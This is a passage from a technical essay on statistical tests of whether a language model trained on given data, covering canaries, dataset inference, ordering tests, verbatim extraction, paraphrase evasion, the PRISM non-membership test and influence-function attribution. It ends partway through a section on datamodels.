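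The reasoning needs no second model. If the draw had no influence on the training data, then whichever string has the lowest loss, the newspaper had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having drawn it. The model may have any number of quirks. Perhaps one string resembles a common product code and has a very low loss for that reason, but this produces a false alarm only if the newspaper happened to draw that string. In general, if the owner reports use when the published string is among the $k$ lowest of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidates, then

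$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

so a place in the top ten of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%. If a canary would come first half the time when the model had trained on it, the likelihood ratio of a first place is 0.5/0.001, or 500, which moves an observer from 50% to 99.8%. Any other rank moves the same observer only to 33%.

The guarantee fails if the owner chooses the string after looking at the model, or tries many strings and reports the best one. An owner who expects a dispute should deposit the list and the draw with someone else in advance. A positive result also doesn't show where the developer found the string. If another site copied the page, including the hidden string, the developer may have trained on the copy.

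Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested this approach by adding one random string to many documents and training language models on the result. The loss on the string fell as they marked more documents, but fell little further beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, since the average loss over many tokens varies less from one random string to another. They also tried replacing letters with characters that look identical but have different computer codes. Readers can't see this mark, but when several owners used it on their own collections, each owner's signal became weaker, which did not happen with random strings.

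Wei and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by looking for canaries that already existed. Posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange contain hash codes, which are effectively random strings, and some of these codes appear in many posts. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on these posts. The test reliably detected codes that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper with thousands of articles could repeat a code that often, but someone with a single manuscript could not.

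An owner can also spread the random signal through the wording of a text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and a program rewrites the text to use words from one list more often than usual. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work in which such a watermark remained detectable when it covered only 5% of the training text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), a newer proposal intended for use in court, includes canaries that steer the topic of a document. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even after a full paraphrase of the documents, which would destroy a random string. All these methods require the owner to act before releasing the data, so they don't work for texts and chats that other people already have.

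### Dataset inference

Authors who planted nothing can still gain accuracy by testing many texts together. In dataset inference, the author supplies suspect texts along with comparable texts that have never left the author's possession. Maini and colleagues describe a procedure that a neutral arbiter could run:

1. Split both the suspect texts and the private texts into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including loss, Min-K% and comparisons with other models.
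3. Fit a linear formula that weights these scores so as to separate the suspect texts in part A from the private ones.
4. Apply the formula to part B, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

Separate parts matter because a formula with 52 inputs would find some difference in part A by chance. Step 3 is needed because no single score works on every kind of text.

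Averaging many texts makes a weak signal usable. If members and non-members differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUC is only 0.56, and a verdict on one text is nearly worthless. But with 1,000 texts on each side, the two averages differ by about 4.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of a few in a million. Averaging makes differences unrelated to training just as detectable. If the private texts are rougher drafts and this alone shifts their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the test will falsely indicate training with an equally small p-value.

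Maini and colleagues avoided this by comparing the training and held-out parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each part, the p-value for Pythia's largest model was below 0.1 on all 20 of the Pile's subsets and often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. When they compared two sets of held-out text, the p-value was above 0.1 all 20 times, which is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%. A threshold of 0.1 is also lenient for an accusation, although many of the results would pass a much stricter one.

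The main practical difficulty is obtaining suitable private data. A publisher could create a valid comparison by randomly withholding a tenth of its articles from publication. This would avoid the differences in quality that arise when comparing drafts with final versions, but other sites would still quote and discuss only the published articles. A positive result would show that the training data depended on what the publisher released, perhaps only through those quotations. The arbiter also needs the model's loss on each text, which a commercial interface may not provide.

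### Tests that use a random order

The order of a dataset can provide a comparison without any held-out text. If someone publishes 1,000 exam questions in random order, a model that has not trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this to check whether a model trained on a benchmark, a set of questions for measuring models' abilities. The tester shuffles the questions $m$ times and computes

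$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. To reach much lower values with little computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 segments, compare each segment's published order with the average over its shuffles, and combine the differences in a t-test. Both sides of the comparison contain the same questions, so they cannot differ in date, topic or style.

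The test was run on a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data included ten benchmarks of roughly 1,000 questions or fewer, each inserted between one and 100 times. The p-values were close to zero for every benchmark inserted ten times or more, and the test sometimes detected one inserted only twice. The method depends on the developer having trained on the questions in their published order. If the developer shuffles the questions first, the model may learn all of them without learning their order.

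Developers normally shuffle their own training data as well, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another. Models retain later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. A developer who suspects that a competitor has built on its model can therefore measure the probability that the competitor's model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, and correlate these probabilities with the order in which the developer used the examples. Because that order was random, the expected correlation is zero if the competitor's model is independent, even if both companies trained on the same documents.

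The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect them because it uses many examples. A correlation of 0.01 over a million examples is ten standard deviations from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and obtained p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The three least detectable Pythia versions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in one of the Pythia models, which is widely used in research. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

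It is harder to test text without access to the model that produced it. One method counts phrases that the text shares with successive batches of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another compares how probable the text is under the original model and under copies whose last stage of training used the data in a different order. This method needs only a few hundred tokens, but someone has to retrain the copies, and most of the evidence comes from very small models. With three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed in this way, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, with wide variation.

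These tests check whether a model was developed independently of another model. They do not show whether either model used a particular record, and the person running them must know the original training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants outside verification could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as its Wikipedia pages.

### Verbatim extraction

In copyright disputes, accusers usually try to show that a model can reproduce their text by giving it the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this as proof of use when the passage is long and hard to predict. If a prompt has $|\mathcal{U}|$ roughly equally plausible continuations and the accuser tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts, the chance that a model that did not use the passage produces the original continuation is at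 most about $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. With 100 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, that is one in ten million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news article, so the claim that the false positive rate is negligible rests on this argument and not on a measurement.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures a test's false positive rate by running the same test on comparable texts that the model did not train on. In an extreme case, the test tells a chatbot to repeat a passage, which it will do whether or not it has seen the passage before. OLMo 2 32B repeated trained and untrained passages equally often. A less obvious case is a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded with a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne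 Gretzky, but also with one that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training.

Ordinary prompts give a more favourable comparison, but reproducing a short passage is still weak evidence. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of the comparison passages. A ten-token match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise an observer's probability that the passage was in the training data from 50% to about 80%.

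Long passages are much stronger evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes a comparison with books published after Llama 3.1's training. The researchers could extract only the copyright notice from one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. A tester with access to token probabilities can also detect memorised passages that the model would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability above a threshold of between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book, was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a particular run of 50 tokens. These thresholds correspond to an average probability of about 0.3 to 0.4 per token, which is high for text that a model has never seen.

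Researchers again chose the comparison texts afterwards, which Zhang, Das and colleagues reject as a way to establish an error rate. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching comparison texts to the tested ones can only be a best effort. When they test a single book, they calibrate against one other book and do not claim a false positive rate. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adds that even a book from after the training cutoff may quote older text that was in the training data. These objections are serious for ten-token matches but matter much less when a model reproduces pages of a novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), a study of four commercial models, reports extracting four whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which no plausible mismatch between books could explain.

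### Completing a text that was not in the data

A verbatim match does not prove that the model trained on the matching document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and it produced the next 25 exactly in about 152,000 cases. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

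They searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, which had passed the filter because of differences as small as a changed character or line break. Under a much stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Most of these were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals, and nothing suggested that the model had reproduced anyone's distinctive prose without training on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-copy experiment on OLMo 2 1B, notes that the sequences this model could complete were often software licences and other boilerplate.

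A second experiment showed that a developer could exploit the gap. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on corrupted versions alone, models could often reproduce the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could do so when half the tokens had been replaced. A developer who trained a model this way could truthfully report that no long run of tokens from the article appeared in the training data.

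These results mean that a test of membership needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. Developers commonly treat a text as a member if it shares a run of $n$ tokens with the training data, but no single $n$ works well, because a large $n$ misses near-copies and a small one counts texts that share only a stock phrase. Cooper and colleagues instead count a text as a member if anything within a chosen distance of it was in the data. Under that definition, most of the 40% are members, so extraction is right about them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that a better distance would be enough, because corrupted copies contain information about the original that a comparison of texts may not reveal. This is another reason for a denial to cover derivatives of a record as well as copies. Under either definition, extraction doesn't identify the source. If a model recites an article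 that appeared on 50 websites, extraction shows that the model trained on the words but not which website's copy it used.

### Reworded training data

A developer who wants to avoid detection can also rewrite the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) model the resulting dispute as an exchange between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor presents a text and a membership score from the developer's model. The developer may have paraphrased its training data. The judge cannot inspect that data and decides by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. Ertan and colleagues argue that the evidence is reliable only if the verdict would be the same whether the developer trained on the original or on a paraphrase with the same meaning.

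To see whether existing tests meet this standard, they built a program that leaves headings, citations and code unchanged and asks a language model for three paraphrases of each prose section. It keeps the version that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA for three passes over original or reworded text from five collections, and ran eight membership tests using the original wording. The best of these compares the model's loss with that of another model. Averaged over the collections, the results were:

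| Text used in fine-tuning | Mean AUC, all tests | AUC, best test | Members caught by best test at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Reworded | 0.58 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Reworded, with names, numbers and dates removed | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

Rewording thus cut the likelihood ratio of a positive result from about 17 to about 6. Full fine-tuning left a stronger trace, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 even after rewording. Ertan and colleagues say this is still inadequate as evidence because the judge does not know how much paraphrasing has shifted the scores and so cannot choose a sound threshold.

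Ertan and colleagues also wanted to show that the models had learned the content despite the rewording. Other language models graded their answers to questions about the texts. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after fine-tuning on the originals and 52.8 after fine-tuning on the reworded versions. These gains are small, so they are only modest evidence that the models retained the content. The prosecutor in these experiments also did not try to adapt. Testing many paraphrases of the suspect text might recover some of the signal, but they leave this for future work.

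Rewording makes used texts look unused, so it mainly helps developers who used them avoid detection. Scores can also make unused texts look used. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that third parties can distort membership scores in either direction by planting text where developers will collect it.

### Why a failed test does not show non-use

Knowing a test's false positive rate doesn't show how often it detects real use. The canary test's false positive rate is 1 in 1,000 by construction, regardless of how many copies of the canary the model trained on, but its chance of detection depends heavily on that number. If BLOOM had trained on 20 pages with the same hidden string, the test might well have found nothing. It would also have found nothing if the developer's software had removed the hidden code and kept the articles.

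Each of the other designs can miss real use. Dataset inference may lack enough texts, and an ordering test fails if the developer trained on the items in a different order. Oren and colleagues point out that no test of this kind could find a benchmark that someone had hidden in a model in encrypted form. Extraction misses most training data even when nobody is hiding anything. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B failed on more than 92% of the passages it had trained on, so a failure lowers an observer's estimate that the model trained on a passage only from 50% to 48.5%. If Mestre gave Claude the first half of an old chat and it did not produce the second half, he would learn almost nothing about whether Anthropic had trained on that chat.

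## Testing that a dataset was not used

Failure to detect a dataset is evidence that it was not used only if the test would probably have detected its use. A developer that denies using a dataset can therefore measure an ordinary test's detection rate on data whose use or non-use is already known. Or it can use PRISM, a test from March 2026 in which a positive result means that the dataset was not used.

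### How much a non-detection is worth

A non-detection multiplies the odds of use by $(1-\text{TPR})/(1-\text{FPR})$, where TPR and FPR are the test's true and false positive rates. With an FPR of 5%, the denominator is 0.95. To cut the odds twentyfold, $1-\text{TPR}$ can be at most $0.95/20 = 0.0475$, so the test must detect at least 95.25% of used datasets.

| Used datasets that the test catches | Non-detection multiplies the odds of use by | Belief in use, starting from 50% |
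|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 95.25% | 0.05 | 5% |

Statisticians often plan experiments for a detection rate of 80%. That is reasonable for someone hoping to find an effect, but a negative result from such a test reduces the odds that the dataset was used by less than a factor of five.

Published tests often fall short of even 80%. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports that three dataset-level tests, run on 25 open models, gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, each test was given 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile and applied to four sizes of Pythia model. The dataset inference procedure of Maini and colleagues detected use in 12 of 16 cases and raised no false alarms. All four misses were on the same collection of web pages, one for each model size.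 A non-detection was therefore no evidence against use for that kind of text, but strong evidence for the other three. An average detection rate can mislead anyone whose dataset is not typical. Here, it would suggest that every non-detection cuts the odds of use fourfold.

A variant that replaces the private comparison texts with machine-written ones failed to flag any of the 16 used datasets and wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 unused ones, so non-detections were slightly more common for used data than for unused data.

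### Measuring the detection rate first

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many documents a test needs. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the dataset that the developer used, and let $e$ be the difference between the average scores of used and unused documents, in standard deviations. The number of documents is then roughly

$$m \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\text{FPR}} + z_{\text{TPR}}}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

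where $z_q$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $q$ of the area below it. For rates of 5% and 95.25% the numerator is about 3.3. If $e$ is 0.2 and the developer used the whole dataset, the test needs about 275 documents. If the developer used a tenth of it, the test needs about 27,500. These figures assume that the average for unused documents is already known precisely, and a comparison group of equal size doubles them.

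The formula overestimated detection rates for small samples. Shihab and colleagues randomly split collections of text, trained small models on one half of each, and checked the formula's predictions in nine cases. With the number of documents that the formula predicted would give a detection rate of 80%, the actual rates ranged from 1% to 74%. Choosing the number by simulating the whole test on documents of known status worked better, giving rates of 79% to 92% in eight cases. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended number.

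Either calculation requires documents the model is known to have trained on and others it is known not to have trained on. Shihab and colleagues point out that an outsider generally lacks these for a closed model. The developer does have them. A developer accused of using 300 private reports could pick other reports it did use, with the same length, number of copies and position in training, and publish how often the test detects them.

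With a good reference model, such a test can work on small collections. Banaei and colleagues compared inserted documents with their matched partners and needed 13 pairs to reach a detection rate of 80% at a 5% false positive rate. They needed 87 pairs with the best reference an outsider could download, which was a version of the model saved before the last stage of its main training. By the formula above, a detection rate of 95.25% would take about 22 pairs in the first case and 155 in the second.

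The matching matters as much for clearing a developer as for accusing one. In that experiment, the average log probability per token rose by at most about 0.033 for forum posts that the model trained on, less than the 0.042 rise for the unused scientific papers. A tester who compared the two would have concluded that the posts were less likely to have been used.

### How PRISM works

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that language models tend to agree on which documents are hard to predict. Training a model on a set of documents weakens this agreement, because the hardest ones become easier and move down the difficulty ranking. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the documents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

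They took Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, and made a second version by training it further on documents from the Pile that no Pythia model had trained on, mixed into six billion tokens of other text. They then compared both versions with Pythia-1b, a larger model that had not trained on those documents either:

| Documents | Correlation with Pythia-1b, original model | Correlation with Pythia-1b, further-trained model |
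|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| PubMed | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| arXiv | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Common Crawl | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hacker News | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The drop is large, but the documents may not account for all of it, because training on six billion tokens of other text would also change how a small model ranks documents. The missing comparison is the further-trained model's correlation on similar documents it did not train on.

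A tester examining a real model has only one version of it, so PRISM constructs a substitute for the other. The procedure is:

1. Choose a reference model that cannot have trained on the dataset, for example because its developer finished training it before the dataset existed.
2. Make a copy of the reference model and fine-tune it on the dataset, while also training it to imitate the target (the model under test).
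3. Score every document with Min-K%++ under the target, the reference and the copy, and rank the documents by each set of scores.
4. Compute $\Delta = \rho_{RT} - \rho_{DT}$, where $\rho_{RT}$ is the rank correlation between reference and target and $\rho_{DT}$ is the one between copy and target.
5. Draw 10,000 random samples of documents from the dataset, with replacement, and recompute $\Delta$ for each. The p-value is the share of samples in which $\Delta$ is zero or less, with one added to both counts so that it is never exactly zero.

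If the p-value is below 0.05, the target is judged not to have trained on the dataset. The reasoning is that such a target should rank the documents more like the reference, whereas a target that trained on the dataset should rank them more like the copy. For example, when the target was Pythia-6.9b and the documents were unused web pages, the correlation was 0.77 with the reference and 0.30 with the copy. $\Delta$ was 0.47 and the p-value was 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 samples allow.

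In step 2, the fine-tuning minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE} + \lambda\tau^2\,\text{KL}$$

where CE is the ordinary loss on the documents and KL measures how far the copy's token probabilities are from the target's. The temperature $\tau$ smooths both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets how much the imitation counts. The tester therefore needs the target's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but not its weights.

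### Results

On the four original Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, PRISM correctly cleared all eight datasets, with p-values of 0.0002 or less in all 32 cases. The further-trained model is a harder test, because it had trained on half of each dataset and not on the other half:

| Dataset | Documents | p-value, used half | $\Delta$, used half | p-value, unused half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
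| PubMed | 500 | 1.000 | −0.26 | 0.84 |
| Hacker News | 500 | 0.354 | +0.02 | 0.01 |
| arXiv | 500 | 0.113 | +0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Common Crawl | 500 | 0.302 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ubuntu chats | 688 | 0.162 | +0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Court opinions | 990 | 0.982 | −0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Enron emails | 359 | 0.128 | +0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Reddit | 650 | 0.817 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

PRISM correctly identified seven of the eight unused halves as unused, missing only PubMed's, and did not misidentify any of the used halves as unused. Dataset inference did much worse on the same model. At a 5% threshold, it detected only two of the five used datasets on which Shetty and colleagues tried it, so treating a failure to detect use as evidence that a dataset was unused would have been misleading for the other three.

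The $\Delta$ column is less reassuring, because $\Delta$ was positive for five of the eight used halves. It should be negative for all of them if training on a dataset makes the target rank documents more like the copy. PRISM avoided wrongly clearing the model on those five only because the samples were too small for the difference to be significant, so testing more documents could cause false clearances. The p-value for the arXiv papers was 0.113 with 500 documents. If the same difference held in a larger sample, the p-value would fall below 0.05 at fewer than 1,000 documents, and PRISM would clear a model that had trained on all of them.

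The dataset must also be large enough. Shetty and colleagues say PRISM can be used with as few as 100 documents, but in their sample-size experiment, p-values were stable only down to about 150 documents. Each document had between 100 and 200 words.

Nobody appears to have replicated PRISM independently so far.

### Whether the copy is a good stand-in

The p-value is for the null hypothesis that $\Delta$ is zero or less. This is equivalent to "the target trained on the dataset" only if the copy ranks the documents as the target would have if it had trained on them. How closely the rankings match depends on $\lambda$, which Shetty and colleagues chose using Wikipedia documents and two models whose training history they knew. They chose 0.7 because at 0.6 they still saw a risk of concluding that used data was unused. A tester can't choose $\lambda$ this way for an unfamiliar model, because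 that requires a version of the model known to have trained on the data.

Light exposure is probably the most serious problem. If a developer used a dataset once, early in a long training run, the target may rank the documents almost as if it had never trained on them. The copy, which has just been fine-tuned on the same documents, will rank them differently. PRISM would then give false evidence, with a very low p-value, that the target had not trained on the dataset. An ordinary membership test would only fail to detect the training.

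In the PRISM experiments, no more than about six billion tokens of training followed any document, whereas frontier models train on trillions. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's average effect on their model had fallen to 68% of its peak after two to four billion further tokens, and to 19% after 25 to 34 billion. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested for effects of ordinary exposure by counting how often 747 sentences from six novels occur in the training data of OLMo 2 and of Pythia. If exposure mattered much, the model family with more copies of a sentence should have had a lower loss on it. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was only −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. The study measured loss on single sentences, so it bears on PRISM only indirectly,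 but it gives little reason to expect a few copies to reorder a large model's ranking.

Rewording the data also weakens the trace it leaves in a model. Shihab and colleagues inserted reading-comprehension questions into the training of a small Pythia model, four times each. Exact copies shifted the model's score on the originals by 1.01 standard deviations, and paraphrases shifted it by 0.70. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. Liu and colleagues found a sharper contrast with news articles that were absent from the training data. Their loss test flagged 88% of these articles after the model trained on near-duplicates, but only 10% after it trained on paraphrases. A change of file format can also weaken the trace. Banaei and colleagues inserted papers converted from their LaTeX source files into training, and the effect was only about a third as large when measured on the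 same papers converted from PDF. A tester who holds the PDFs could therefore miss most of the signal even if nobody tried to hide it. PRISM has not been tried on a model that trained on reworded data, but a weaker trace would make a false clearance more likely.

PRISM cannot test a single document, since there is nothing to rank. It also assumes the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, and Shetty and colleagues say it cannot handle partial use. If a company had trained on 3 of a scientist's 300 chats, the other 297 would dominate the ranking, and PRISM would probably indicate that the company had not used the dataset.

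A target much stronger than the reference model is another untested case, and the available evidence is discouraging. When Shetty and colleagues used references with 70 million and 160 million parameters to test the further-trained 410-million-parameter model, PRISM wrongly cleared it in six of eight cases. The larger targets in the main experiments, up to 17 times the size of the reference, had trained on none of the data, so they show only that PRISM can clear models that did not use it. Any open model an outsider might use to test a frontier model would be at a similar disadvantage. The developer could do better by using one of its own earlier models as the reference.

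Whether a clean reference is available depends on the data. For private chats, almost any model from another company will work, unless the chats leaked. For a novel from the 1990s, every capable open model may have trained on the text or on long quotations from it. If the reference and the target both trained on a dataset, their rankings might agree for that reason, and PRISM could falsely indicate that the target did not train on it.

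### What a pass supports

PRISM cleared seven of eight unused halves and none of the eight used ones. Suppose a new test closely resembles the experiments, with a recent, undisguised exposure and a reference larger than the target. If the true rate of false clearance is the nominal 5%, a pass lowers an observer's belief that the dataset was used from 50% to about 5%. But finding no false clearances among eight used halves is compatible with a rate as high as 31%, and at that rate the belief falls only to 26%. The real uncertainty is larger because all eight came from a single trained model, and nobody has measured the rate for a frontier model.

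Even a fully reliable pass would apply only to one dataset and one version of a model. If Anthropic ran PRISM on several hundred of Mestre's chats and Claude passed, that would be some evidence that the company had not trained that version on the chats as a whole. It would not rule out training on the two or three chats that described the repeat array, on a paraphrase of them, or on a colleague's notes about the same system. It also would not show what the agents read during their search.

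## Tracing an output to training examples

A developer can admit that a record was in the training data but claim that it made no difference to a particular output. Training data attribution is relevant to that claim because it estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The estimates stand in for an experiment that would take too much computation to run in full.

### Retraining without the example

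In leave-one-out retraining, researchers delete one training example, train the model again, and measure how the output changes. Ranking a corpus of a billion documents this way would take a billion training runs, one for each document.

Even a few runs would be hard to interpret, because two runs on identical data produce different models. Let $w$ record which examples the developer used, $f(w)$ the resulting model's output (for instance, its loss on a particular answer), and $\hat f(w)$ an attribution method's prediction of that output. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error into two parts:

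$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but no analysis of the data can remove the variance, which comes from random choices during training. An attribution method can therefore predict how new models would behave on average, but not how one particular model would have behaved.

People usually care about one particular model, though. Mestre, for example, is worried about the version of Claude that the agents ran. Ilyas and Engstrom make such questions answerable by fixing every random choice, including the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so that the output depends only on the data. The answer holds only for those choices, and the same chat might have mattered more or less if the batches had been in another order.

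### The influence function

Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. They estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly less in training, then extrapolate linearly to estimate the effect of removing it entirely.

Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

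$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the trained model, and with $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the share of $z$ in the average and so removes it. At a minimum the slope is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

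Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters a long way. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated shift in the parameters when $z$ is removed, and the chain rule converts this into a change in the loss on a query $q$, the output in question:

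$$\ell(q,\theta_{-z}) - \ell(q,\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would make the output less probable, so $z$ supported it.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and always predicts that number. Its training data are the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is squared error. The best fit is the mean, which is 4 with the 10 and 2 without it. The influence estimate uses the second derivative of $(\theta - x)^2$, which is $H = 2$, and the slope of the loss on the value 10, which is $2(4-10) = -12$. These give $d\theta/d\epsilon = 12/2 = 6$, so removing the 10 ($\epsilon = -1/4$) shifts the fit by an estimated $-1.5$, to 2.5.

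The estimate is too small because the true fit, $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, follows a curve, while the influence function follows the curve's tangent. For a mean, the estimated shift from removing one of $n$ examples is $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift. That is three quarters here, but the error is negligible for one example in a million. The error grows with the share of the data removed, and removing half would give an estimate half as large as the true shift. Predicting the loss on a query adds another error. If the query is the value 2, removing the 10 lowers the loss from 4 to 0, but the formula predicts a fall of 6, to an impossible $-2$.

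### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Language models satisfy neither condition, so $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal, which they call damping. Size is another obstacle, because the full matrix for a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. The main methods differ in how they simplify it:

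| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | None |
| TrackStar | Correlations among compressed gradients of training examples and queries | One pass over the data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | One pass |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with its curvature values measured again | Two passes |

Gradient similarity compares the gradient of a training example $z$ with that of the query. A training step on $z$ moves the parameters against the gradient of $z$, so if the two gradients point the same way, the step also makes the queried output more probable. TrackStar also reduces the weight of gradient directions common to many queries, which would otherwise dominate every score.

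K-FAC approximates the matrix one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. For a single token, the gradient of those weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss at its outputs. K-FAC treats the inputs and slopes as statistically independent, which lets it describe the block with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one.

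Gradients also take a lot of storage. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes 62.4 GB. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress it to about 116 KB. They checked their scores against retraining on GPT-2. Retraining was impractical for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so there they measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, the versions that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining best. This supports the compression, but it doesn't show how well EK-FAC itself predicts retraining at 32 billion parameters.

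### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. A researcher retrains the model many times on random subsets of the data, records each output, and fits a formula that predicts the output from the list of included examples. The formula is usually a sum with one weight per example. TRAK avoids most of the training. It compresses gradients by random projection, applies a version of the influence formula to them, and averages the results over several trained models or saved states.

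Researchers grade all these methods with the linear datamodeling score:

1. Remove a random share of the training data, such as 1%, and repeat this to get many reduced datasets.
2. Retrain on each reduced dataset and record the output.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance.

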